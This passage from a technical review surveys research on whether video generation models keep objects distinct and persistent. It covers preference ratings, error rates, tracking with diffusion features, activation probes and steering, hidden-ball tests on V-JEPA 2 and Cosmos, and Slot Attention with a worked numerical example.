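Twenty people compared pairs of anonymous clips from the 14 models, making 361 comparisons in all. They judged the match with the description, the realism of the motion and the permanence of the objects together. Zhang, Yu and colleagues converted the results into ratings like those of chess players, with an average of 1,500. A model rated d points above another should win a share

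1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their comparisons, which is about 76% for a lead of 200 points.

| How the model uses the first half | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Regenerates the whole scene | Wan 3.0 Prime 1,724; MiniMax H3 1,724; Seedance 2.5 1,650 |
| Continues from the end | PWM-WROP 1,680; Grok Imagine 1,457; LTX-2.3 Extend 1,453; MAGI-1 1,248 |
| Repaints the frames it receives | Runway Aleph 2 1,518; Wan-VACE 1,507; Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 1,493; Kling O3 Pro 1,471; Cosmos3 Super 1,409; LTX-2.3 Dev 1,399; HY-OmniWeaving 1,269 |

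The uncertainty ranges of the top four models overlap, so their order means little. Models in the last group are also at a disadvantage, because a model that repaints the first half of a clip cannot show what happens in the second half. This mismatch may partly explain Gemini's extra balls.

### How often do clips contain errors?

The WROP ratings measure which clips people preferred, not how often a model got the objects right. Zhang, Jing and colleagues measured error rates. They gave five generators from 2025 the first frame and a caption from each of 2,486 real videos, chosen for showing a clear physical process. Some were third-person footage, and others came from cameras worn by people working in kitchens. Two annotators with science or engineering degrees checked each generated clip for physical errors, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The table gives the percentage of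 clips with at least one error.

| Model | Third-person | First-person |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8 | 96.4 |
| Sora 2 | 79.2 | 96.6 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4 | 97.5 |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1 | 92.0 |

While 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips contained an error, many of these errors had nothing to do with keeping objects separate, such as ice that grows as it melts or fragments of a solid that turn liquid. The annotators recorded a permanence error when something appeared, vanished, duplicated or changed identity without a cause. They used a separate category when something remained but its texture or fine structure changed abruptly. This second category was among the two most common in both kinds of footage. The other was permanence errors in first-person clips, and implausible materials and changes of state in third-person clips.

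Zhang, Jing and colleagues conclude from examples that failures concentrate where objects touch and where changes can't be undone, as in collisions, cutting and crushing. This seems plausible, but they don't report error rates for contact and non-contact scenes. In their closest measurement, 16 untrained viewers watched real clips mixed with generated ones that had clear errors. The viewers told the two apart better when the scene changed faster, while the strength of the forces had a less consistent effect. Since all the generated clips contained errors, this measures how noticeable the errors were, not how often they occurred.

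Viewers often missed even these clear errors. They rated the faulty third-person clips as realistic only 25 to 37 percentage points less often than real ones, and the faulty first-person clips 48 to 62 points less often.

He and colleagues set harder tasks, such as driving a toy car through a maze, untangling cables or packing a bag. VGI-Bench has 27 such tasks, each of which starts from one picture and a written instruction. A score from 0 to 1 for reaching the goal, C, multiplies a score for obeying a checklist of N rules:

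score = C · (1/N) · Σ_i 1 / (x_i + 1)

Here x_i is the number of times the clip breaks rule i. The best model, Seedance 2.0, averaged 51.0 out of 100 and completed only 14.0% of tasks without breaking any rule. People solved 97.1% of tasks, although they only had to draw or describe the solution.

These scores are a poor measure of object errors in particular. The maze checklist has five rules, one of which forbids extra cars. A clip with one extra car that otherwise succeeds gets half credit on that rule and full credit on the other four, for a score of 90 out of 100. He and colleagues show examples of inconsistent objects, one of three recurring kinds of failure alongside broken physics and broken rules, but don't count them. They also used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score the clips, and it agreed with human preferences in 73.2% of pairs. In the Physion-Eval study, a related model,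 Gemini 3.0 Pro, missed about three-quarters of the faulty third-person clips and 90% of the faulty first-person ones.

### What does training on moving objects teach?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues themselves built PWM-WROP, the best of the models that continue a clip from its end. They further trained Cosmos3-Nano, an NVIDIA video model, on 1.5 million WROP clips. PWM-WROP has 16 billion parameters and won 73% of its comparisons, even though its pictures were only 320 by 192 pixels. It handled all six scenes in the table of failures correctly.

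We can't tell how much this training improved Cosmos3-Nano, because the study gives no rating for the model before training. The test scenes also came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so the result shows that a video model can learn to handle new versions of familiar scenes. That is easier than learning the general rule that hidden objects still exist.

PWM-WROP ranked first on the moving-screen test but eighth on collisions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues suggest that permanence and solidity may need different internal representations. But each group of scenes had only 36 to 96 comparisons in total across the 14 models, so a model's rank in one group is based on about 5 to 14 of them.

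Accurate motion in familiar scenes doesn't show that a video generator can handle unfamiliar ones. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, first released in 2024, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained video diffusion models from scratch on simulated balls that rolled, collided or fell. The models received the first three frames, which were enough to work out each ball's speed, and generated the rest. After training on three million videos of a rolling ball, the largest model in this test, with 310 million parameters, had an average speed error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring speed in the correct videos. When the ball's speed or size was outside the training range, the model's error rose to 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside that range. A smaller model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

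The models seemed to imitate similar training videos instead of applying a rule. When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on slow and fast balls, it often sped up or slowed down balls of medium speed. Another model, trained on fast balls moving left and right, sometimes made a slow ball moving right turn round. Kang and colleagues suggest that the leftward videos were the closest match. A rightward video would always have been closer in velocity, so the model must have matched videos in some other way.

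In the experiment most relevant to object identity, all the red objects in training were balls and all the blue ones were squares. When given three frames of a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square immediately afterwards. It also turned red squares into red balls. The shape changed to match the colour in all 1,400 tests. Similar experiments with other pairs of features showed that the model preserved colour first, then size, then velocity, and shape last.

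One possible reason for this order is the training objective. A ball covers about 79% of a square of the same width, so drawing the wrong shape gets roughly a fifth of the square's pixels wrong, while the wrong colour gets all of them wrong. The training data also gave the model no reason to expect a red square, and the learned association between colour and shape outweighed the supplied frames that showed one. The model changed the object's shape but didn't lose the object, since the new frames still showed a single thing of the right colour. People watching the tunnel effect may likewise see one object continue even though its colour changes.

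Other results were more encouraging. In some training videos, a blue square moved while a red ball stayed still. In others, the ball bounced off a wall while the square stayed still. When both objects moved at once, the model generated both motions correctly. This is what we would expect if the model processed each object's motion separately, at least in such a simple scene.

More varied training also helped with new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues made scenes with a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations. They trained a 456-million-parameter model on some of these and tested it on ten others. People judged 67% of its videos physically abnormal after training on 6 combinations, 18% after 30 and 10% after 60. The number of training videos also rose, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

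He and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger models. They compared three open video generators with versions that another team had fine-tuned on a million synthetic clips of abstract reasoning tasks. The table shows how many points the VGI-Bench score changed with fine-tuning, grouped by how closely the test tasks resembled the training tasks.

| Model | Same structure | Partly similar | Different |
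|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | +40.5 | +17.1 | +6.2 |
| Wan 2.1 | +13.8 | +3.2 | −3.6 |
| LTX-2.3 | +9.1 | +5.4 | +3.7 |

The three models improved mostly on tasks similar to the training tasks, though two also improved a little on different ones. They had already trained on large amounts of ordinary video, so familiar and unfamiliar scenes are harder to tell apart than in Kang and colleagues' simulator. PWM-WROP's gains might be similarly uneven on scenes from outside WROP.

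### Following objects in real footage

Video models do much better when they only have to follow objects in existing footage. *Video Diffusion Models Excel at Tracking Similar-Looking Objects Without Supervision* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this with a method called TED. It adds noise to a real clip, runs the denoiser of the video generator I2VGen-XL on it once and records the activations. TED starts with a correct outline of each object in the first frame. For each position in a later frame, it finds the most similar activations nearby in earlier frames and copies their object labels. The generator needs no training in tracking.

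A score of 100 in the table means the method finds every object's region and outline perfectly. DIFT uses the activations of an image diffusion model, which processes each frame separately. The other two methods were trained on video but also process frames separately when tracking.

| Method | Ordinary clips | Similar-looking objects | Two identical balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED | 77.6 | 66.0 | 90.2 |
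| DIFT | 75.7 | 60.7 | 55.1 |
| Spa-then-Temp | 74.1 | 59.6 | 48.9 |
| SMTC | 73.0 | 57.5 | 68.6 |

TED combines the video model's activations with those of an image diffusion model, which capture appearance better. On ordinary clips, the best video activations alone scored 66.3, well below DIFT. But appearance doesn't help with identical balls, and there TED did best using only the video activations. These must therefore contain something that distinguishes objects that look the same, though it could be each ball's current motion or position rather than a lasting label for the ball.

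Shrivastava, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Point Prompting*, used video generators to track points on moving objects. They painted a small red dot on an object in the first frame of a real video, partly covered the video with noise and had the generator restore it. The dot moved with the object's surface, so simple software could follow it by colour. It disappeared when the object passed behind something and returned in the right place when the object came out again. This method worked better than earlier ones that used models not trained for tracking, and often about as well as specialised trackers trained without labels.

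At first, the dot often faded within a few frames, since red dots are rare on real objects. Shrivastava and colleagues solved this by estimating the noise twice at each step, once with the marked first frame and once with the original, and exaggerating the difference:

ε̃ = (λ + 1) · ε(marked) − λ · ε(original)

Here λ is a positive number that sets how strongly the method favours a video with the dot. The network itself stays the same.

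Success at tracking doesn't require experience of moving objects. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Image Diffusion Models Exhibit Emergent Temporal Propagation in Videos*, used an image generator that had never trained on video. They let patches in one frame attend to patches in the previous frame, then used the attention weights A to carry an object's mask M forward:

M_t = A · M_{t−1}

This worked well on standard tracking tests, with some tuning on the first frame and a segmentation network to sharpen the masks. A model can therefore follow a distinctive object largely by matching its appearance from frame to frame. DIFT's low score on the identical balls suggests that video training matters more when appearance isn't enough to tell objects apart.

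### Why good tracking doesn't prevent merging

A tracker receives evidence about the objects throughout a clip. Even under heavy noise, a real clip of two deer contains traces of two moving animals. When one deer comes out from behind a tree, the footage shows where and when, and the model only has to match it to the deer that went in. A generator making its own clip starts from pure noise, so it has to produce a second deer of the right size and colour at the right time, without footage of the deer's return to copy.

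A tracker can also use the activations from whichever part of the network works best. In I2VGen-XL, one block of layers scored 66.3 on ordinary clips, while the other three scored between 24.8 and 47.6. The activations that distinguished similar objects were most useful at high noise levels, when little of the objects' appearance was visible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network mainly determines coarse motion at these levels and adds details of appearance later. If so, a generator could keep two deer distinct while setting their paths and still mix their features when it draws their coats. FLUX seems to have a similar problem with still pictures, where it often assigns patches to the right animals early but doesn't maintain the assignment.

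Mistakes in the early steps may also survive to the end. In partly denoised videos from four open models, He and colleagues checked whether the emerging solution to each task was right. Between any two of the steps they compared, less than 1% of solutions changed from wrong to right. Between steps 20 and 40, 90.6% stayed the same, and the rest changed from one wrong solution to another. The tasks were puzzles, so the result may not hold for the number or identity of objects. If it does, a second car that appears early in denoising could become sharper in the later steps instead of disappearing.

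So far, the evidence on tracking and on errors comes mostly from different models. I2VGen-XL is much older than Seedance 2.5 or Gemini Omni Flash, and nobody appears to have measured how well the two newer models track identical objects. Researchers could study both tracking and errors in one model by regenerating real clips of similar animals from more and more noise, and recording the noise level at which the animals begin to merge. This would show how much of the original footage the model needs to keep the animals separate. Probes of its activations could show whether it still distinguishes the animals after they merge on screen.

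The fading red dot suggests another reason why objects vanish. The generator could keep the dot throughout the video, and did so when Shrivastava and colleagues strengthened the signal. Without the stronger signal, the dot disappeared, probably because videos without such dots were far more common in training. A ball that goes behind a screen might fail to reappear for the same reason, even if the model's activations still contain information about it.

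## Do video models hold more about objects than their videos show?

The WROP tests by Zhang, Yu and colleagues score only finished clips, so they can't show whether a generator has lost the information about a vanished ball or still holds it without using it. Several studies from 2026 examined the internals of video models instead. Together, they tested whether activations distinguish possible from impossible events, whether activations contain an object's speed and direction, and whether a model's prediction still includes an object that has gone out of sight.

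### Running a generator backwards

A generator normally starts from noise, so it has no internal states for a real video that someone else filmed. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, recovered approximate ones by running the generation process in reverse. In each ordinary step, the denoiser estimates a velocity v, the direction in which the latent z should move to become cleaner, and the program moves the latent a little that way:

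next z = z + Δt · v(z, t)

To go backwards, they subtracted the step:

previous z ≈ z − Δt · v(z, t)

The reversal is approximate because an exact one needs the velocity at the earlier point, and the program hasn't found that point yet. When the researchers ran the generator forwards from the recovered noise, it reproduced the original video with only minor flaws.

Esmati and colleagues probed three generators (WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B) using clips from two benchmarks, IntPhys and InfLevel, which pair possible events with impossible ones. The impossible events in IntPhys fall into three categories: an object vanishes behind a screen (object permanence), changes shape while out of view (shape constancy), or reappears somewhere its motion can't explain (continuity). For each block of the network, they averaged the activations over the whole clip and trained a linear probe to classify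 the clip as possible or impossible.

The probes on WAN averaged 81.27% accuracy across its blocks and both benchmarks when its input was halfway between noise and video. The large version of V-JEPA 2, which learns to predict the features of missing parts of a video and doesn't generate pixels, averaged 71.36%. Probes on the raw latents scored at chance (50%) in every category. The latents must contain the difference between the clips, because the autoencoder can restore the videos from them. The denoiser evidently converts that difference into a form that a linear probe can use.

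The generators' advantage over recognition networks disappeared on IntPhys 2, which has realistic scenes and moving cameras. All the models scored between about 55% and 68%. The generators were slightly ahead on solidity, and LTX did best on continuity, but the recognition networks led on whether objects keep their properties.

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, found that the ranking also depends on the probe. They counted an IntPhys 2 scene as correct only if both possible clips scored above both impossible ones, which would happen about 17% of the time by guessing. With linear probes, a larger LTX model got 49.7% of scenes right, close to the best recognition network's 51.0%. With probes that use attention to compare different moments, it got 48.4%, while the recognition networks got 58.8% to 73.9%. The test had only 51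 scenes, so the figures are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that generators hold more physical information than other video models.

Esmati and colleagues also added random noise to one block's output at a time while the generator made a video. They reversed the new video and measured how far the probes' predictions shifted towards "impossible". In WAN and CogVideoX, disturbing the early blocks had the largest effect, although the probes worked best much later, at about block 21 or 22 of 30. In LTX, disturbing early or late blocks had the largest effect. This is weak evidence that the generators use the information the probes detect, because noise in an early block disturbs everything after it, and the shift is measured with the same probes, which may respond to general damage.

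Those probes were tested on real or rendered clips, not on the generators' own mistakes. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026) tested a probe on CogVideoX-2B using clips from seven other generators. People had rated the 3,563 clips for physical common sense, and the probe scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations differed mainly by which generator had made the clip, and a probe trained on one generator's clips averaged only 0.54 on another's. Even so, Tang and colleagues trained a small network to read the physics signal and used it to drop unpromising videos partway through denoising. This worked as well as choosing the best of four finished videos and took 37% less time.

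### Does spotting an impossible clip require objects?

A model could detect many impossible events without following any object. If a cone goes behind a screen and a cube comes out, a list of the shapes before and after would reveal the change. If one ball goes in and none comes out, a rough count is enough. A stricter test would send a red ball behind one screen and a blue ball behind another, then bring each out from the other's screen. The list of objects would stay the same, so the model could detect the swap only by tracking which ball went where.

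Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied how V-JEPA 2 and another recognition network, VideoMAE-v2, detect impossible IntPhys clips in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*. For all three IntPhys categories, information about whether a clip was possible became easy to read about a third of the way through the networks. The ability to tell shuffled frames from ordered ones appeared at the same depth, but the ability to count objects did not follow this pattern. When they blocked attention between nearby moments in this part of V-JEPA 2, accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy at naming objects in photographs fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%.

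These results are consistent with a general sensitivity to incoherent sequences. The activations that separated possible from impossible clips overlapped with those for direction of motion no more than expected by chance. If V-JEPA 2 stored each object's path and checked it for violations, we would expect more overlap. Joseph and colleagues conclude that it uses separate representations for the two tasks. They didn't test diffusion models, which might differ.

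Even simpler cues may be enough for part of the task. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), a plausibility probe scored 69.8% on a video network's first layer, nearly as high as the 70.1% it scored on the best layer.

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the most direct reason for doubt. Xie and Alanwar trained part of V-JEPA 2 further on artificial scenes in which every object jumped to a random position in every frame. These scenes could not teach the model to follow an object, but its IntPhys accuracy still rose from 84.2% to 88.7%, a gain with an uncertainty range of 0.6 to 8.8 points. Before this training, the model scored 80.0% on permanence, 81.7% on shape constancy and 90.8% on continuity. These scores are based on V-JEPA 2's prediction error for each clip, so they don't apply directly to Esmati and colleagues'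 probes. But they show that a model can get better at IntPhys without learning that objects persist.

### Speed and gravity at the ball's location

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) tested whether video generators represent specific facts about objects. The generators were Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, with 5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers used a physics simulator to make 200 videos each of a rolling ball, two colliding balls and a ball flying through the air. They added noise to each video's latent, ran the denoiser once and trained linear probes to predict quantities the simulator had recorded.

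The table compares probes that averaged the activations around the ball or balls with probes that averaged them over the whole frame. The scores are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Quantity | Wan: ball | Wan: frame | CogVideoX: ball | CogVideoX: frame | Open-Sora: ball | Open-Sora: frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
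| Strength of gravity | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Launch angle | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Angle between two balls' paths | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

For a single ball, a region of 1% to 2% of the patches gave better readings than the whole frame. The relation between two balls was much harder to read, and the pair's total momentum was easier to read from the whole frame.

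Choosing the region gives the probe some help, because the simulator supplies the ball's path. Kneifl and colleagues tested this with a region of the same size that followed a mirror image of the path. That region still gave some information about direction, so part of the signal comes from knowing where to look, but the region on the ball gave much more. The path also can't explain why the strength of gravity was readable from the ball's activations at a single moment, with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81. One position doesn't reveal an acceleration, so the denoiser must have combined information from several moments and stored the result where the ball was.

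V-JEPA 2 seems to do this differently. Joseph and colleagues found that after the first third of the network, they could read a ball's direction from patches across the whole frame.

The probes on Wan and CogVideoX also worked in changed scenes. Kneifl and colleagues replaced the ball with a can, changed the floor or the camera angle, or increased the number of colliding balls from two to five. They kept each probe's direction in the activations and used ten videos of the new scene to correct its scale. The median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but 0.30 for Open-Sora. With five balls, the probes on Wan and CogVideoX still predicted each ball's own speed and direction, with an R² of at least 0.92.

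That last result is good evidence of binding, since a list of five speeds wouldn't be enough to match each speed to its ball. But the binding may depend entirely on position, because each ball's motion is stored at that ball's patches. Every ball stayed visible in these scenes, so they don't test what happens to the information when a ball has no visible patches of its own.

### Steering a ball with a probe

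To test whether the generators use this information, Kneifl and colleagues took 52 starting noises that produced a ball rolling left. During the first quarter of the denoising steps, they pushed the activations in the direction that a probe associated with rolling right. For comparison, they changed the prompt to ask for a ball rolling right, or pushed the activations toward rolling left with the same strength. The table gives the percentage of clips with each result.

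| Change and result | Wan | CogVideoX | Open-Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push right: ball rolls right | 45 | 35 | 31 |
| Prompt for right: ball rolls right | 30 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Push left: ball rolls right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push left: ball still clearly rolls left | 77 | 50 | 33 |

The push to the right reversed the ball more often than the prompt did, and the push to the left never reversed it, so the generators do use something that the probe found. However, the pushes also caused damage, as the last row shows. The ball was already moving left, so a push to the left should have changed little, but in Open-Sora it left only a third of the clips with clear leftward motion.

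Kneifl and colleagues managed to steer only one quantity, the direction in which the ball rolled. The probe they used had a separate set of weights for every place and moment in the clip, and 200 videos were too few to train such detailed probes well for the other quantities. Their accurate probes for speed and gravity used averaged activations instead. When they tried to steer direction with that kind of probe, weak pushes had no effect and strong ones ruined the video before the ball turned.

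The success is also harder to interpret because the detailed probe's weights can encode where a ball rolling right appears at each moment. The push may therefore have specified a different path instead of changing a property attached to the ball.

### Hiding the ball

Xie and Alanwar tested persistence directly. In their scenes, a ball moves along a row until the row is hidden from the model. There are two possible futures: the ball carries on, or it vanishes. The two versions are identical outside the hidden strip, so the visible parts give no clue. V-JEPA 2 has an encoder, which turns video into features, and a predictor, which fills in the features of missing parts. The test uses both:

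1. The encoder processes the visible parts of the video.
2. The predictor fills in features for the hidden strip.
3. The encoder processes each of the two futures in full, with nothing hidden.
4. Software checks which future the prediction is closer to, at the place where the ball should be.

If p is the prediction, and z₁ and z₀ are the encoder's features with and without the ball, the score is

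e = (‖p − z₀‖ − ‖p − z₁‖) / ‖z₁ − z₀‖

A positive score means the prediction is closer to the future with the ball. In one control, the ball never appears, which shows how often the score is positive by default. In another, a ball leaves the picture just as the strip is hidden, so a model that only predicts a ball somewhere should not pass. Xie and Alanwar also scored a copy of the last visible features, which is what a model would produce if it repeated its last view.

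The table gives the percentage of 60 scenes in which the middle-sized of three V-JEPA 2 models made a prediction closer to the future with the ball.

| Scene | 0 seconds | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| Moving ball, never shown | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Moving ball, copy of last view | 98 | 100 | 92 | 58 |
| Stationary ball | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 |
| Stationary ball, never shown | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 |
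| Stationary ball, copy of last view | 92 | 80 | 98 | 98 |

V-JEPA 2 lost track of the moving ball within 0.3 seconds and did worse than simply copying the last view of the ball. The smaller and larger models lost track of it just as fast.

The result depends partly on how much of the surroundings is visible. In a version of the test closer to V-JEPA 2's training, Xie and Alanwar hid a fixed block in every frame and about 90% of the rest of the picture. The middle-sized model then kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds, though the other two still lost it quickly. The predictor may usually fill a gap from what surrounds it at the same moment, and use earlier frames only when little else is visible. That would explain the middle-sized model's result, but not the results of the other two.

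"Lost" also means only that the prediction was closer to the empty strip than to the strip with the ball. On a scale from 0 (empty strip) to 1 (strip with the ball), the prediction for the moving ball scored 0.43 after half a second, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball. A trace of the ball remained, but it was too weak to make the prediction look like a ball.

### Available information and a maintained state

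The encoder did much better. A linear probe on its features detected a visible ball every time. When a box closed over the ball and moved away, a probe on the box's patches still detected with 91% to 100% accuracy whether the ball was inside, for 3.5 seconds. But the same kind of probe, applied to the predictor's output for the place where the box was about to open, detected the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after longer delays.

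The information was therefore available, but the predictor didn't maintain the ball as part of the scene. The encoder needs no memory to pass the box test because it processes the whole clip at once, so patches from the end of the clip can draw on the frames in which the ball went into the box. If the model maintained the ball, it would still represent the ball when and where it was hidden, and this would affect what the model predicts there.

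Probes on diffusion models give limited evidence of memory or prediction, because the generators could draw on other frames. Esmati and colleagues gave the generators complete clips, including the frames in which the object came back or failed to. Kneifl and colleagues' generators likewise had access to noisy versions of all the frames. After two balls collided, the activations still held some information about the balls' earlier speeds, and before the collision they held even more about the later speeds. The generators could take these speeds from other frames without remembering or predicting them. A generator making its own clip doesn't have this help, which also limits what tracking in real footage can show.

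Xie and Alanwar didn't test a diffusion model, but they did test Cosmos-Predict1-4B, which generates video one chunk at a time and has access only to earlier chunks. They hid a ball in a box and compared the probabilities that Cosmos gave to two next chunks, one in which the box opens to show the ball and one in which it is empty:

memory = [log P(ball) − log P(empty)] − [the same difference for a control]

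In the control, the ball left the picture when the box closed. With a stationary box, the memory score was +20.7 after about one second (positive in 97% of 30 scenes) and +18.7 after two (positive in 87%). With a moving box, the scores were −2.7 and −10.3. Cosmos could keep track of a hidden ball that stayed in place but not one that moved with its container.

Cosmos apparently retained the information that the scene contained a ball, but not that the ball was in the box. Of the four senses of representing an object, this is closer to category than to persistence. The choice of control matters because the moving box scored +20.1 after one second when compared with a box that had never held a ball, which looks like memory of the ball in the box.

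### Teaching a predictor to keep the ball

The encoder already had the information, so Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on artificial scenes in which a ball goes into a box that later opens. When a moving box opened after half a second, the share of predictions that included the ball rose from 5% to 100%. It was still 100% after almost three seconds, while both controls stayed at zero.

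The training and test scenes came from the same software, so a high score was expected. The score was still 85% to 97% against backgrounds from real video. But the predictor had become overconfident. When Xie and Alanwar gave it final frames in which the ball was gone, in the test with the hidden strip, it still predicted the ball in at least 65% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap.

The kind of training also determined what the predictor learned. Another version was trained on real videos, with part of the picture hidden from some moment until the end of the clip. It kept a moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds, but mostly as if the ball had stopped where it was last visible. A third version learned from artificial scenes without the special training on boxes. It scored slightly higher on IntPhys than the version trained on boxes (94.3% against 93.3%), but its predictions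 included a ball hidden in a closed box in at most 30% of scenes.

With real hands, the encoder was a problem as well as the predictor. Xie and Alanwar added a coin to videos of open palms that then closed. A probe on the encoder detected the coin 75% to 89% of the time while the hand was open, but only 56% to 59% once it had closed (chance was 50%). Most of the information about the coin was missing, so they had to train the encoder too. In the few new clips they tried, the new model distinguished a coin in the hand from one taken away earlier, but its IntPhys accuracy fell to about 30%, well below chance.

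PWM-WROP, the video generator that Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained on WROP clips, may have improved by learning to use information about hidden objects that Cosmos3-Nano already had, or by learning to represent those objects for the first time. Running the hidden-ball test on both models would help distinguish between these explanations.

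## Do networks built with object slots do better?

Most image and video generators have no built-in parts for individual objects, so they have to learn to represent objects separately. Some researchers instead give a network slots, a set of vectors each meant to represent one object.

Object slots are meant to prevent the superposition catastrophe, in which the features of several objects get mixed together. Greff and colleagues argue that each object therefore needs a self-contained representation, which a network can relate to others without damaging it. These representations would work like symbols in a computer program, but would consist of learned features, which help networks generalise. In a network that divides pictures into patches, a slot would gather all of an object's patches into one vector.

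### How slots compete for patches

The standard method is Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the picture into feature vectors x_1 to x_N, one for each location. These vectors also contain information about position.
2. The program draws K starting slots, s_1 to s_K, at random from one learned distribution.
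3. The network calculates how well each location i matches each slot j:

   M_ij = k(x_i) · q(s_j) / √D

   Here k and q are learned conversions into keys and queries with D numbers each.
4. Each location divides its attention among the slots, so the slots compete for it:

   a_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il)

5. Each slot takes the weighted mean of what it won, where v is another learned conversion:

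   u_j = Σ_i a_ij · v(x_i) / Σ_i a_ij

6. A small network, the same for every slot, uses u_j to update the old slot. Steps 3 to 6 then repeat, for three rounds in training.
7. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture y_j and a mask m_j. The masks add up to 1 at every pixel, and the rebuilt picture is Σ_j m_j · y_j.

Training reduces the squared difference between the rebuilt picture and the original, without using any outlines or labels.

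Step 4 is the main difference between Slot Attention and ordinary attention. In ordinary attention, each query divides its weight among the patches, and two queries can concentrate on the same patch. In Slot Attention, the more of a patch one slot takes, the less remains for the others.

For example, suppose a picture has four patches, two red and two blue, and a single number describes each patch: +2 for red and −2 for blue. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the learned conversions and replace each slot with its weighted mean. Two slots start at random values of 0.3 and 0.1. A red patch matches slot A with 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and slot B with 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so slot A gets

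e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.60

of it. Slot A gets only 0.40 of each blue patch, and its new value is

(2 × 0.60 × 2 + 2 × 0.40 × (−2)) / (2 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.40) ≈ 0.39

The table shows the next rounds.

| Round | Slot A at the start | Slot B at the start | A's share of each red patch | A's share of each blue patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.39 | −0.39 | 83% | 17% |
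| 3 | 1.32 | −1.32 | 99% | 1% |

After three rounds, slot A is at 1.98 and slot B at −1.98, so one slot has almost all of the red and the other almost all of the blue. The random start matters because two identical slots would get equal shares in every round and never separate.

Any slot can hold any kind of object, because all slots start from the same distribution and use the same learned weights. Locatello and colleagues compare slots to object files for this reason. The shared distribution and weights also allow the number of slots to change after training.

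### From simple shapes to photographs

Researchers usually test slot models by comparing their masks with the true outlines of the objects. The most common score, the foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI), considers every pair of pixels that lie on objects. It checks whether the masks and the true outlines agree on whether the two pixels belong together, then corrects for chance:

FG-ARI = (agreement − chance agreement) / (perfect agreement − chance agreement)

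Random grouping scores about 0% and perfect grouping scores 100%. The score excludes the background, so a mask that spills over an object's edge into the background isn't penalized.

On simple computer-made scenes, Slot Attention scored 98.8% for plain three-dimensional shapes, 91.3% for flat coloured shapes and 99.5% for Tetris-like blocks. The last figure leaves out one of five training runs, in which the model divided the pictures into stripes. When Locatello and colleagues replaced the competition between slots with an ordinary network that produced separate vectors, the scores fell to 60.4%, 60.3% and 25.1%, so separate vectors alone were not enough to achieve the high scores.

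The model was trained with seven slots on pictures of up to six objects, but it also separated objects well in pictures of up to ten when given eleven slots. Colour wasn't essential, since a version trained on grey pictures of the three-dimensional shapes scored 98.5%.

Textured surfaces were harder. On CLEVRTex, which has varied materials and backgrounds, *Spotlight Attention* (Chakravarthy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports an FG-ARI of 62% for Slot Attention with 11 slots and 45% with seven.

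*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) reports that Slot Attention failed on photographs, grouping pixels without regard to what they showed. It produced striped masks even with a pretrained DINO encoder, whose features already contain a lot of information about objects. The paper suggests that a network can quickly reduce its error on pixels by matching simple statistics such as colour. This helps it find objects only when each has a distinct colour.

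DINOSAUR, the model introduced in that study, has slots that rebuild DINO's features instead of the pixels. If h contains those features, training minimises

‖Decoder(slots) − h‖²

DINO's features are fairly uniform within an object, so a slot can describe many of an object's patches at once. DINOSAUR, which reconstructs these features instead of pixels, was the first slot model to find objects in varied photographs without labels, motion or depth. An encoder trained from scratch worked about as well as a pretrained one, so the improvement came from changing what the model reconstructs.

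Features from a masked autoencoder (MAE) also worked well as a target, with an FG-ARI of 37.7% on photographs compared with 40.9% for DINO's features. This is further evidence that the MAE's features contain more information about objects than its weak score in Li and colleagues' same-object test suggested.

### Slots inside a diffusion model

Unlike DINOSAUR, which reconstructs features, the model in *SlotDiffusion* (2023) can generate images because its decoder is a diffusion model with slots in place of a prompt. The denoiser receives the slots through cross-attention, and training minimises the usual denoising error. This error also trains the slots, because noise is easier to remove when the slots describe the picture well.

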